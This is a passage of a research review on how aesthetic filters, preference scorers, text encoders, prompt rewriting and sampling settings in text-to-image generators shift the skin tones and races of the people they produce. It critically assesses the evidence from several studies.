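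About 60% of the 428,632 training images are photographs from an English-language photo contest website, where members rated one another's entries between 2002 and 2012. Each photograph has around 210 ratings. Another 34% are AI-generated images that 294 enthusiasts rated, with the 50 most active supplying 87% of the ratings. The last 6% are images from the web that 18 volunteers rated. Most images in the two smaller sets have a rating from one person. Schuhmann gave the three sets equal weight because he preferred the results.

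The scores also mean different things. Contest members judged how good a photograph was for a theme, such as skyscapes, while the volunteers rated each image by itself. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor mainly learned the taste of English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. Their conclusion is a reason to check how the predictor scores images of people with different skin tones, but it isn't evidence that the predictor favours light skin.

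### Which captions pass the aesthetic filter

LAION used the predictor to select about 1.2 billion images with English captions and scores of at least 4.5. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on this collection. About 625,000 of the images, roughly one in 1,900, score 6.5 or more, and researchers often use this subset to fine-tune generators.

Taylor and colleagues searched the captions for words that name an identity and measured how often each word appeared in the subset. Their measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), compares the pass rate for images with a given word to the overall pass rate:

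$$\text{PMI} = \log \frac{P(\text{score} \geq 6.5 \mid \text{word in caption})}{P(\text{score} \geq 6.5)}$$

A value above 0 means that images whose captions contain the word pass the filter more often than average. Words for women had the highest value of all the identity terms, while images with captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were more likely to be filtered out. Images with captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians also passed more often than those with captions mentioning Jews or Muslims.

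Images whose captions mentioned African or Asian people passed the filter more often than those whose captions mentioned European, Caucasian or Latino people. This may not mean that the filter increases the share of darker-skinned people, because, as Taylor and colleagues point out, captions usually don't mention that someone is white. A portrait of a white woman captioned "young woman by a window" counts towards "woman", the most successful term, but not towards "European". The comparison therefore includes most of the pictures whose captions name a minority, but only a small and probably unusual share of the pictures of white people.

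The words are also ambiguous. Taylor and colleagues report the same PMI, −0.95, for "white" and for "Latino" and its variants, which corresponds to a pass rate of roughly 40% to 50% of the average, depending on the base of the logarithm. But 9,617 images in the subset have "white" in their captions and only 26 have a form of "Latino", and Hong and colleagues found that "white" in crawled captions overwhelmingly describes clothing. The pass rate for "African" may instead be inflated by images without people. When Taylor and colleagues looked at a sample of 27 images with scores of at least 6.5 from this collection and two art collections, 20 showed landscapes, nature or cities and only 7 showed people. A photo of an African elephant at sunset would probably score well, which would raise the pass rate for "African" without adding any dark-skinned people to the dataset.

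They also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, and none of those were among the 6,191 images from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Filtering at that score could reduce the number of dark-skinned people in the art used to train a generator. But the predictor gave low scores to three-dimensional objects in general, including European sculpture, and high scores to Japanese landscape prints, so subject and medium probably explain much of the gap.

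Taylor and colleagues didn't measure skin tone. To learn whether the filter skews the data toward lighter skin, someone would need to label the skin tones of people in images that score above and below the threshold. In the audit, realistic landscapes, city scenes and portraits scored well and abstract art scored badly, which suggests that the score mainly tracks realism. Taylor and colleagues think "photorealism" would be a more accurate name for it than "aesthetics".

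### Attractive faces and racial appearance

Preference scorers could also favour lighter skin indirectly, if raters treat an attractive face as a sign of a better image and their idea of attractiveness includes light skin. Mannering and colleagues tested the first of these conditions with 47 participants, who ranked sets of four faces that they believed were all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they also rated as more attractive. This held whether the instructions asked about image quality or aesthetic preference, but the effect was stronger for aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking, so their rankings may have influenced those ratings.

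The scorers showed the same pattern. Mannering and colleagues used an image-editing network to strengthen or weaken each of 40 facial attributes in 100 celebrity portraits, then correlated the strength of each edit with the scores. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation for PickScore (0.64), two versions of HPS (0.68 and 0.52) and MPS (0.49). It ranked fourth for ImageReward (0.30), whose rater instructions emphasized personal taste the least.

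One of the 40 attributes was pale skin, and it wasn't among the five strongest for any scorer. This makes a very strong direct preference for light skin unlikely. However, the fifth-strongest correlation was 0.27 for ImageReward but 0.51 for PickScore, so pale skin could still correlate considerably with PickScore. LAION-Aesthetics correlated most strongly with blond hair, at 0.37. Blond hair usually accompanies light skin, but the researchers saw no overall pattern in that scorer's top attributes.

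Mannering and colleagues also tuned a small generator of celebrity faces with PickScore and compared 1,000 images from before and after, using the same starting noise each time. A classifier's label for a face commonly changed from non-white to white after tuning. Because only the tuning changed, this links the shift to the tuning more directly than any comparison between commercial generators could. They describe the tuned faces as lighter-skinned, but they classified race and didn't measure skin tone. In another test, which optimised the starting noise with HPSv2.1, the classifier already labelled every face white before optimisation, so the test couldn't have revealed a shift away from other groups.

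Attractiveness is probably easier to correct for than race. The researchers adjusted each score based on the face's predicted attractiveness. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and the newest HPS score from 0.33 to 0.09. In principle, developers could do the same with skin tone, but errors in measuring it, such as those caused by lighting, would carry over into the corrected scores.

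### Changing a person by changing the noise

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested the racial shift on a larger scale, with a method called ReNO. It leaves the generator alone and searches for the starting noise that gives the highest score:

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} R(G_\theta(\varepsilon, p), p)$$

In this formula, $p$ is the prompt, $\varepsilon$ the noise, $G_\theta$ the generator and $R$ the scorer. The program generates an image, works out which small change to the noise would raise the score, makes that change and repeats:

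$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \eta \nabla_{\varepsilon_t}\left[K(\varepsilon_t) + \lambda R(G_\theta(\varepsilon_t, p), p)\right]$$

The step size is $\eta$, the term $K$ keeps the noise normally distributed, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the score. Abdel Magid and colleagues ran 100 steps with each of three generators that produce an image in one pass: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α.

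The experiment needed starting images of people from different groups. Its prompts didn't mention race or gender, and the generators rarely produce such a mix from prompts like these. The researchers used another generator, FLUX.1-dev, to make 360 reference pictures, three for each combination of four racial groups, two genders and 15 occupations. For each picture, they then searched for noise that would make the fast generators produce a similar person. The prompt named the gender for the first 200 steps of this search and only the occupation for the next 200. The search didn't always succeed, so they classified the race of the person in each image before and after ReNO.

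On average across the three generators, 89.2% of the images of non-White people changed to show White people when HPS was the scorer, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for plain CLIP. The vast majority of images that initially showed White people still did so afterward.

The scorers probably caused much of this shift, though part of it could be a return to the generators' usual output. The starting noise came from a careful search, and almost any large change to it might bring back the White doctor that the generator normally produces. But that drift should have turned people White whether the process raised or lowered the score. When Abdel Magid and colleagues ran it in reverse, with $\lambda = -1$, to lower the score, non-White people mostly kept their classification, and with HPS and ImageReward more of the other images became Black. The exact percentages are less informative,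 because the researchers followed ReNO's defaults and gave each scorer a different weight (5 for HPS, 1 for ImageReward and 0.01 for CLIP).

### What the race labels measure

To classify generated images by race, the researchers compared each image's CLIP vector with those of portraits from the Chicago Face Database, much as Hong and colleagues did. They averaged the portraits' vectors for each of eight race-gender groups and assigned each image to the group with the most similar average. The labels are based on how the people in the portraits described themselves, which avoids using a model to classify race directly, but the method has other weaknesses.

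A CLIP vector represents the whole picture, including clothing, background and lighting. The database contains plain portraits, while the test images show people such as firefighters and chefs at work. The method has no "unclear" category, so a slight shift in the vector can change the race assigned to a borderline face. When the scorer is CLIP, or a model developed from it like HPS, optimisation could shift the vector in a way that changes the race label more than the person's appearance.

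This last problem can't explain the whole result. ImageReward is built on a different model, BLIP, and still turned 76.1% of non-White images White, and the published examples show obvious changes in the people. The labels are probably accurate enough to show a large shift in racial appearance, but not to distinguish 76% from 70%.

These results are less useful for studying skin tone. Abdel Magid and colleagues considered measuring it but decided against it because the estimates depended heavily on lighting and shading, and because skin tone leaves out features such as hair texture. Many of the depicted people who changed from Black to White must also have become lighter-skinned, but someone who changed from East Asian to White might have kept the same skin tone.

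The researchers also scored sets of generated pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person, without optimising anything. HPS and ImageReward tended to rank White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest". This order doesn't follow skin tone, because scorers responding mainly to lightness should generally rank Asian people above Black people. Another scorer, VQAScore, ranked White people above Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones. Using it for tuning or selection could strengthen role skew without changing the overall mix of people much.

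### Preference tuning in video generators

Tuning affects more users than noise optimisation because it changes the generator itself. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced possible bias from human choices to the scorers and then to a tuned video generator.

In two datasets of human choices between images, the preferred image showed a White person 43% and 40% of the time, more often than any other group. These shares also depend on how often White people appeared in the images raters chose from, so they don't establish on their own that raters favoured White people.

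The scorers didn't consistently favour White people. Cai and colleagues had FLUX generate people from seven ethnic groups doing 42 everyday activities, and scored the images against prompts that mentioned only "a person". HPSv2.0 gave images of White people the lowest average score. HPSv2.1 scored Black people lowest and Latino people highest, while PickScore scored East Asian people highest. These results conflict with Abdel Magid and colleagues' ranking for HPS, but the two studies used different images and prompts. Also, if a generator draws one group less convincingly, that group may score lower for reasons unrelated to race.

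Cai and colleagues then tuned a video generator with each scorer and had three vision-language models label the ethnicity of the people it produced for "a person". They measured over-representation as a group's share minus an equal share. Tuning with HPS seems to make the videos much less White, as over-representation of White people fell from 0.64 to 0.37 with HPSv2.0 and to 0.43 with HPSv2.1. It rose to 0.68 with PickScore.

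Converting the values back into shares corrects that impression, because the equal share changes between versions. The published values for each version add up to zero across only the groups that appeared, so the equal share must be one divided by the number of those groups. Four groups appeared before tuning, so the equal share was 25%, but only two appeared after tuning with either HPS version, which raised it to 50%.

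| Perceived ethnicity | Before tuning | HPSv2.0 | HPSv2.1 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 89.0% | 86.7% | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Middle Eastern | 8.1% | 13.3% | 7.1% | 8.6% |
| East Asian | 1.7% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Black | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Latino | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

The White share barely changed with HPSv2.0 or PickScore and rose by about four points with HPSv2.1. With both HPS versions, the share of Black and East Asian people fell to zero. At ten videos for each of 42 prompts, that is a loss of only 5 videos of Black people and 7 of East Asian people, too few to support a firm conclusion. The generator was already so skewed that tuning had little room to make it worse. The study doesn't strongly support the idea that preference tuning in general makes generated people whiter, and it didn't measure skin tone.

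### Changing only the lightness of the skin

All the tests so far compare different people, or versions of one person that differ in many ways at once. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, isolated lightness by editing the skin within a single image. A program outlined the skin and shifted its lightness (L*) up or down by 5, 10 or 15 points, blending the edges and leaving the rest of the image unchanged. On real photographs, a 15-point shift changed the ITA by about 30 degrees, enough to move light skin past the intermediate category.

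Xu did this with 210 real faces from FairFace and 54 faces generated by SDXL, then scored every version with LAION-Aesthetics, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward. For scorers that need a prompt, Xu used only "a photo". Xu compared each version's score with that of its original, so differences between people, poses and cameras cancelled out.

On the real faces, LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore gave the highest scores to photographs close to the original and lower scores when the skin was lightened or darkened. LAION-Aesthetics penalised darkening slightly more than lightening. The pattern was too weak to establish for ImageReward, and HPSv2's scores hardly changed with the edits.

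Xu calls this a fidelity preference, meaning that the scorers penalise departures from the original photograph. To test whether the penalty was specific to skin, Xu applied the same lightness shifts to everything except the skin. The resulting penalty was 0.81 times the skin penalty for LAION-Aesthetics and 1.22 times for PickScore, and neither ratio was clearly different from 1. The name fits LAION-Aesthetics best, because it also penalised blurring and changes of hue. PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred images, so it doesn't reward fidelity in general.

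For the generated faces, by contrast, LAION-Aesthetics scores rose as the skin got darker across the whole range. Xu also simulated best-of-4 selection and compared the ITA of the selected images with that of randomly chosen ones. Negative values in the table mean that selection favoured darker skin.

| Scorer | Shift in ITA, generated faces | Shift in ITA, real faces |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | −26.1° | +0.2° (not significant) |
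| HPSv2 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| PickScore | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| ImageReward | −0.2° (not significant) | −1.3° (not significant) |

LAION-Aesthetics strongly favoured dark skin on generated faces, but this preference disappeared on real faces. HPSv2's preference reversed on real faces, and PickScore's weakened. An audit that used only generated faces would have missed these differences.

Xu attributes the score differences to other things that SDXL changes along with skin tone, such as lighting and composition. This could account for differences between separately generated pictures. It doesn't fully explain why darkening the skin within one picture raised its LAION-Aesthetics score, since the composition and background stayed the same. SDXL's lighting may make faces look artificial, and darkening the skin may make them look more like photographs. That would fit Taylor and colleagues' finding that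 the predictor gives photorealistic images higher scores, but nobody has tested this explanation.

The remaining effects on real faces are small but may not be negligible. HPSv2's shift of 4.3 degrees towards lighter skin came from choosing among four images. If the shift grows with the number of candidates as in the earlier calculation, it would be about 10 degrees when choosing among 100. HPSv2 was also the only scorer whose response clearly differed between racial groups. It slightly favoured lighter versions of White and Middle Eastern faces and darker versions of Black faces, which would push each group towards its stereotypical skin tone. With 30 photographs per group, the test could have missed similar patterns in the other scorers.

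### Why the race and lightness results can both hold

Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS turns most non-White people White, while Xu found that HPSv2 barely responds to a large change in skin lightness. These results are compatible because the experiments changed different things. When ReNO turns a Black doctor into a White one, the hair, facial features and sometimes the whole composition also change. Xu lightened a Black man's skin by 15 points but kept his face and hair the same, so most people would still see a Black man. A scorer could favour White faces because of features other than skin lightness, even if lightness itself barely affects its scores.

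Such a scorer would still lighten the average skin tone in a generator's output if it raised the share of White people, whatever feature caused the higher scores. The lack of a lightness preference in Xu's test is therefore not evidence that scorers leave skin tones unchanged.

Xu's test compares each edited photograph only with its own original, so it also can't show whether an unedited photograph of a dark-skinned person scores lower than one of a light-skinned person. That comparison matters most for selection because it is the kind that filters and best-of-n selection make. Xu accepts that the study neither confirms nor refutes the findings about race.

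The score rankings that Abdel Magid and colleagues report, however, come entirely from generated pictures, and Xu's results are a reason to doubt that they apply to photographs. How much this matters depends on where a developer uses the scorer. For filtering web photographs, the relevant tests are those on real faces, and they give only weak evidence that skin lightness directly affects scores. In tuning, noise optimisation and best-of-n selection, the scorer receives only generated images, so quirks in how it scores them affect the results. For example, a program that uses LAION-Aesthetics to pick the best of four SDXL portraits could choose darker faces than a random choice would, because of the preference for darker skin that Xu treats as an artefact, even though the same scorer showed no such preference on photographs.

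## Text encoders, prompt rewriting and sampling

After a generator has been trained and tuned, the skin tone it produces for a prompt like "a doctor" can still depend on how a text encoder turns the words into vectors, whether a language model rewrites the prompt first, and the settings of the sampler, the program that removes noise step by step. Researchers can test these stages more directly than training because they can change one while keeping the trained network the same.

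### Which faces CLIP matches with "a person"

Early versions of Stable Diffusion read prompts with CLIP's text encoder, so a preference built into CLIP might affect the default skin tone. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) looked for such a preference by having CLIP rank eight captions for each of 86,744 face photographs from FairFace. One caption was "a photo of a person", and the other seven each named a racial or ethnic group.

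The plain caption ranked highest for 47.9% of White faces, fewer than 17% of Middle Eastern faces, and 5.0% or less of Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Latino faces. Random ranking would put it first 12.5% of the time.

Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) ran a simpler test in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, comparing the plain caption only with one that named the person's own group. They used two collections of photographs and CausalFace, a collection of synthetic faces. The table gives the percentage of faces that matched the plain caption better.

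| Faces | CausalFace | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 51.2 | 54.1 | 32.6 |
| Black | 1.0 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Asian | 0.05 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

CausalFace contains Asian, Black and White versions of the same 100 starting faces, with clothing and background kept as similar as possible. The gap in that column therefore can't come from differences in where people of each group tend to be photographed.

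Among the CausalFace images, CLIP's similarity to the plain "a person" caption was highest for Asian women, not White people, and lowest for Black men. White faces may match the plain caption better than the one with "white" in it because "a photo of a white person" matches all faces poorly, which would be expected if training captions rarely call people white. Asian faces match the plain caption well, but match the caption with "Asian" in it even better.

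Neither study measured skin tone, and the pattern doesn't follow it closely. Many East Asian people have light skin, yet the plain caption ranked highest for them about as rarely as for Black people.

### From text vectors to skin tones

Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder, while these tests compare texts with images. The diffusion network learns from its own training images which pictures go with each text vector. As long as "a doctor" and "a dark-skinned doctor" have different vectors, a perfectly trained network would learn the mixture of people its training images show for each, no matter how close either vector is to CLIP's vectors for White faces.

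Smith and colleagues call the text encoder the first entry point for bias, and argue that an encoder which ties "doctor" mainly to men restricts the output before generation begins. This is too strong for the reason above, but an encoder could still cause a skew in more limited ways. If it gives "tan skin" and "brown skin" nearly the same vector, the network can't reliably distinguish the requests, which would cause rendering skew. Real networks also treat similar vectors similarly, so if an encoder places "an American" close to "a white person", the network may draw on pictures of white people for prompts about Americans, especially when it has few training examples for the exact wording.

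Some older generators are more directly exposed to CLIP's associations because they use both its text and image encoders. They start from an image and repeatedly change it to increase its CLIP similarity to the prompt. In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) found that CLIP and two similar models associate White people more strongly with in-group words than they do Asian, Black or Latino people. According to Balestri, Wolfe and Caliskan also found that CLIP-guided generators could lighten the skin of a Black person in the starting image when the prompt named a national identity. This is evidence about skin tone itself, but CLIP guidance is closer to optimising an image for a preference scorer than to how Stable Diffusion uses CLIP.

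### Dialect and small changes in wording

*DrawL* (Williams, Fitzmorris and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest test of how wording affects skin tone in Stable Diffusion. The researchers wrote 607 prompts in mainstream American English, based on prompts people had submitted to another generator. They then edited each one to include a grammatical construction common in African American English, usually changing no more than a word or two. Each prompt had versions for "a man", "a woman" and "a person", making 1,821 pairs, none of which mentioned race or appearance.

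The researchers generated four images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used a classifier to assign each person in them a step on the Monk skin-tone scale. They measured the association between the prompt's dialect and the distribution of skin tones with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). Across all prompts it was 0.272, and the African American English versions produced darker skin. The effect varied a lot between constructions.

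| Construction | Example | Cramér's V | Skin tones became |
|---|---|---|---|
| "finna" for "about to" | who finna break a house of legos | 0.730 | darker |
| "done" for a completed action | that done climbed into the hollow | 0.437 | darker |
| "be" for a habit | who be camping in the winter | 0.410 | darker |
| "is" left out | a pig who real cute | 0.247 | darker |
| "ain't" | something ain't quite right | 0.197 | lighter |
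| two modal verbs | that should ought to slow down | 0.139 | lighter |

The remaining three constructions had values between 0.105 and 0.146. Values this low are weak evidence of an effect, because Cramér's V comes out above zero even when there is no real association. If the prompts were spread evenly over the nine constructions, each comparison would involve about 1,600 images, and chance alone would give a value of about 0.07, or about 0.13 for a single gender. The values for "finna", "done" and "be" are far above these levels, but the shifts towards lighter skin are less certain.

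Williams and colleagues suggest that people caption photographs on blogs and social media in their own dialect, so the training data links a dialect with the people who speak it. This would also explain the lighter skin in some results, because "ain't" and double modals are common in the Ozarks and the American Southeast, where most speakers are white. The explanation is plausible, though they proposed it after seeing the results. They didn't include a control with odd wording that belongs to no dialect, but unfamiliar wording by itself probably doesn't darken skin, since some of the constructions seem to have lightened it.

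The experiment shows that a prompt's wording can change skin tone in images from the same trained model, but not whether CLIP or the diffusion network learned the association. CLIP must at least encode "finna" and "about to" differently, but the diffusion network could have learned from its own training captions what that difference implies about the person. Finding out which one learned it would require training the same diffusion network on the same images with a different text encoder.

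Other small changes in wording may matter. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes a program that uses a language model to find readable prompts with the most skewed output, and reports that subtle modifiers can greatly increase demographic bias. Because the program searches for bad cases, its results don't show how generators usually behave.

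### Language models as text encoders

Many newer generators use a general language model as the text encoder. The model receives the user's prompt along with a fixed instruction, called a system prompt, which might tell it to describe colours, quantities and positions. The generator can use the model's internal vectors directly, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four generators that use language models with four that use older encoders. They generated ten images for each of 1,024 prompts, and a vision-language model labelled gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The generators with language models were further from an equal mix on average. This comparison can't show that the encoder is responsible, because the two sets of generators also differ in their training images, captions and tuning.

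In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers removed the system prompt from two of the generators. The table gives the ethnicity scores, where 0 means equal shares for all groups and 1 means the largest possible skew.

| System prompt | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.826 | 0.828 |
| None | 0.809 | 0.799 |
| Written for each prompt to avoid stereotypes | 0.741 | 0.709 |

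Removing the default instruction reduced the skew by only 2% to 4%, so that instruction can't be the main cause. The tailored instructions in the last row worked better, but this doesn't show where the skew comes from, because an instruction to vary people's ethnicity could offset a skew from the training images just as well as one from the encoder.

The wording of such instructions also matters. A fixed instruction to be fair slightly increased the average skew across the four attributes, from 0.859 to 0.880 for Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 for SANA 1.5. Park and colleagues measured ethnicity and general appearance, not skin tone on a scale, so the effect on skin tone could be larger or smaller.

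### What happens when a language model rewrites the prompt

Like Lens, many commercial systems use a language model to expand the prompt before it reaches the text encoder. If the model turns "a doctor" into "a fair-skinned doctor in a bright clinic", the rewrite sets the skin tone before image generation starts.

A rewriter can also remove information about skin tone. When OpenAI connected DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT, it had ChatGPT remove public figures' names from prompts. A request for a famous Black athlete would then lose its clearest clue to skin tone unless the new prompt described it. Other rewrites seem to address skin tone but leave it unspecified. In one of Park and colleagues' tests, "a doctor" became "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", where "diverse" describes the settings rather than the person. Rewriting users' prompts in this way had almost no effect on the measured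 skew.

Even a rewriter that names skin tones evenly is limited by how often the generator follows the prompt. Suppose a generator gives dark skin to 5% of doctors by default. A rewriter adds a skin tone to half of all prompts, choosing dark skin 40% of the time, and the generator follows 60% of those requests, roughly the accuracy Lu measured. Dark skin would then appear in about 12% of images because of the rewriter and in another 2.5% by default, for a total of 14.5%. If the generator followed every request, the total would be 22.5%.

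Companies have used hidden changes to make generated images more diverse. In *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* (2022), OpenAI announced a technique applied "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI reported that users were then 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds, but its announcement didn't explain how the technique worked. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes unrequested text in some of the images, which is consistent with hidden words being added to the prompt. Google paused Gemini's generation of people in February 2024 after it produced inaccurate historical pictures. Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong.

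According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the people DALL-E 3 generated by default tended to be white, female and young, so the company instructed ChatGPT to describe more diverse people when rewriting users' prompts. OpenAI scored several versions by how well the rewritten prompts met its guidelines. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the adjusted ones 64.0, while adding a second rewriting step with another language model raised the score to as much as 77.1. The extra step would have made the system slower and more complex, so OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, a choice that partly determined the default skin tones users saw.

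The same document reports that early versions of the rewriter sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. Naming one person's ethnicity could also change how someone else in the picture looked. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian and didn't give a violinist's ethnicity, the violinist tended to look Asian too, but describing the guitarist as African had no such effect. A rewriter that specifies ethnicity for only one of two people may therefore change the skin tone of both.

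### Prompt revision as a source of cultural bias

The most detailed study of prompt rewriting is *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, which Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues published in 2026. They wrote 280 prompts about everyday situations, such as "a living room", and submitted each without a country and then in 31 combinations of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. They collected the rewritten prompts and images from DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5.

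One study measured how much naming a country changed prompt rewriting by turning each rewritten prompt into a vector and computing its distance from the version with no country. The distance was smallest for the United States, at 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. It reached 0.47 for prompts about Finland in Finnish. When a user names no country, the rewriters apparently produce something close to what they would for the United States.

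Translation may explain part of the difference between countries, since the American and British prompts were in English, like the prompts without a country. In a follow-up test on Switzerland, the researchers separated the effects of language and rewriting and found that rewriting still had an effect of its own.

The rewriters also used a small set of stock words for some places, whatever the topic. For Swiss and Nordic contexts, at least one of the ten most distinctive words, such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet", appeared in 77% to 96% of the prompts. Most people in these countries have light skin, so this kind of stereotyping is a poor proxy for skin-tone bias.

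Urman and colleagues tested whether rewriting changes the pictures by giving both the original prompts and GPT Image's rewritten versions to two open generators that have no rewriter, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev. They kept all other settings the same and had a vision-language model describe the results. The rewritten prompts added kangaroos and the outback to Australian pictures, and pubs and cobblestones to British ones. For each generator, 13 to 15 words became significantly more common in the descriptions, and only one or two became less common.

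Because only the prompt changed, this test shows that rewriting caused the additional stereotypes. Some stereotypes appeared without rewriting. For India, the open generators produced bindis and dhotis from the original prompts, and rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. The test covered only four English-speaking contexts and one rewriter.

Urman and colleagues didn't measure skin tone, but the stock words a rewriter adds could plausibly affect it. In Lu's test, FLUX.1-dev produced pale skin far more reliably when the prompt also mentioned things like snow. A rewriter that adds snow to most Finnish scenes could therefore make people paler without mentioning skin. Researchers could test this with the same experimental design by labelling the skin tones in both sets of pictures.

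### How guidance can amplify a skew

With the text vectors ready, sampling begins. At each step, most diffusion models predict the noise twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + w\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\right]$$

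The guidance weight $w$ controls the exaggeration. At $w = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Higher weights make pictures match the prompt better but reduce their variety. The default is 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4 for FLUX.2.

In an idealised version of this process, the probability of an image $x$ becomes proportional to

$$p(x)\left(\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)}\right)^{w}$$

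where $p(x)$ is its probability without a prompt and $p(x \mid c)$ its probability with one. Suppose that 70% of the people a model generates without a prompt have light skin, and that the figure for "a doctor" is 80% before any exaggeration. Treating each skin-tone group as if it were a single image, the weights at $w = 7.5$ are

$$0.7\left(\frac{0.8}{0.7}\right)^{7.5} \approx 1.906 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.3\left(\frac{0.2}{0.3}\right)^{7.5} \approx 0.014$$

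for light and darker skin. The light-skinned share is 1.906 divided by the sum of the two, or about 99%.

Guidance doesn't always favour the majority, though. It exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions for the prompt and for an empty prompt, so the prediction for the empty prompt matters as much as the prompt itself.

| Light skin without a prompt | Light skin for the prompt, $w = 1$ | $w = 3$ | $w = 7.5$ |
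|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 92% | 99% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 80% | 44% | 2% |

In the last row, most people have light skin both with and without the prompt, yet strong guidance makes nearly everyone dark-skinned. The same guidance weight could therefore give generated doctors lighter skin and generated prisoners darker skin, widening the skin-tone gap between the two roles.

These figures are extreme because they are calculated as if pictures differed only in skin tone. The fraction in the formula measures how strongly a picture suggests the prompt. If pictures of light-skinned and dark-skinned doctors suggest "a doctor" equally strongly, guidance favours both equally and the share stays at 80%. If the light-skinned ones suggest it 10% more strongly, the share rises to 88% at $w = 7.5$. Guidance amplifies a skew only to the extent that the network treats skin tone as evidence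 for the prompt. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If the fraction has the same distribution in every group, the idealised target keeps the same group shares at every guidance weight.

Real samplers also miss the idealised target. The formula describes finished images, but the sampler works on noisy ones. Reaching the target exactly would require exaggerating the distribution of finished images and then adding noise. Guidance adds the noise first and then exaggerates, which gives a different result except in special cases, such as $w = 1$. The network's predictions are also imperfect, particularly for combinations of prompt and noise that were rare in training, and the sampler takes a limited number of steps. The 99% figure therefore illustrates the mechanism and does not predict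 the output of any generator.

### Race and gender at different guidance weights

Kim and colleagues generated portraits for 33 occupations at five guidance weights. Their main results are about gender. In FLUX.2, the share of women in an occupation's portraits varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points between the weights, even though the trained network stayed the same.

Another test covered race in Stable Diffusion 3, using four groups. By its measure, the racial mix varied by 20.2 points between guidance weights. The distance from equal shares averaged 48.3 points and was 53.0 at the worst weight. Modifying guidance to keep the shares steadier reduced the variation to 16.0 points, but the average distance only to 45.1. Guidance clearly affects the racial mix, but most of the skew remained after this partial correction.

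The gender results also support the idea that guidance pushes away from the empty prompt's mix, not simply towards the majority. The turning point, meaning the share of women at a low weight above which a higher weight increases that share, was about 61% in Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% in FLUX.2. It would be 50% if guidance always favoured the majority. Kim and colleagues concluded that the models' output for an empty prompt leans female. When they shifted the empty prompt's vector towards "male", the turning points fell to 52% and 50%.

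Skin tone should behave similarly, with a turning point that depends on the skin tones the model produces for an empty prompt, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this. Skin tone could also change for a reason that doesn't apply to race or gender, because high guidance weights often make colours too saturated. This could change the measured skin tone even if the sampler produced exactly the same people, and a race classifier might not detect any difference.

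A correction made at one guidance weight may not hold at another. Kim and colleagues tested two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers' methods had made more balanced at the default weight of 7.5. When the weight changed, the share of women in the images varied by 13.2 points in one version and 19.3 points in the other. An audit that doesn't report the guidance weight is therefore hard to compare with others.

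### Sampling steps and added noise

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) studied other sampler settings in *How I Met Your Bias*, again without retraining the models. They generated portraits of a lawyer with Stable Diffusion 2.1, using between 6 and 250 steps. The share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased, so women fell from about 1 in 20 lawyers to 1 in 77.

Labelling errors might explain part of this. A vision-language model labelled each person as male or not, and pictures made in very few steps are usually worse. When nearly everyone is a man, random errors mostly mislabel men as women, so a higher error rate at low step counts would produce the same pattern. The researchers kept only pictures with a clearly visible face, which makes such errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

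Their experiments with handwritten digits avoid this weakness, because a program can read the background colour directly and the true share in the training data is known. They trained a small model on digits with coloured backgrounds, where 90% of the examples of each digit had the same colour. The model used the usual colour less than 90% of the time with few steps, and more than 90% of the time with many. The same trained network could therefore reduce or amplify a skew, depending on a setting users can change.

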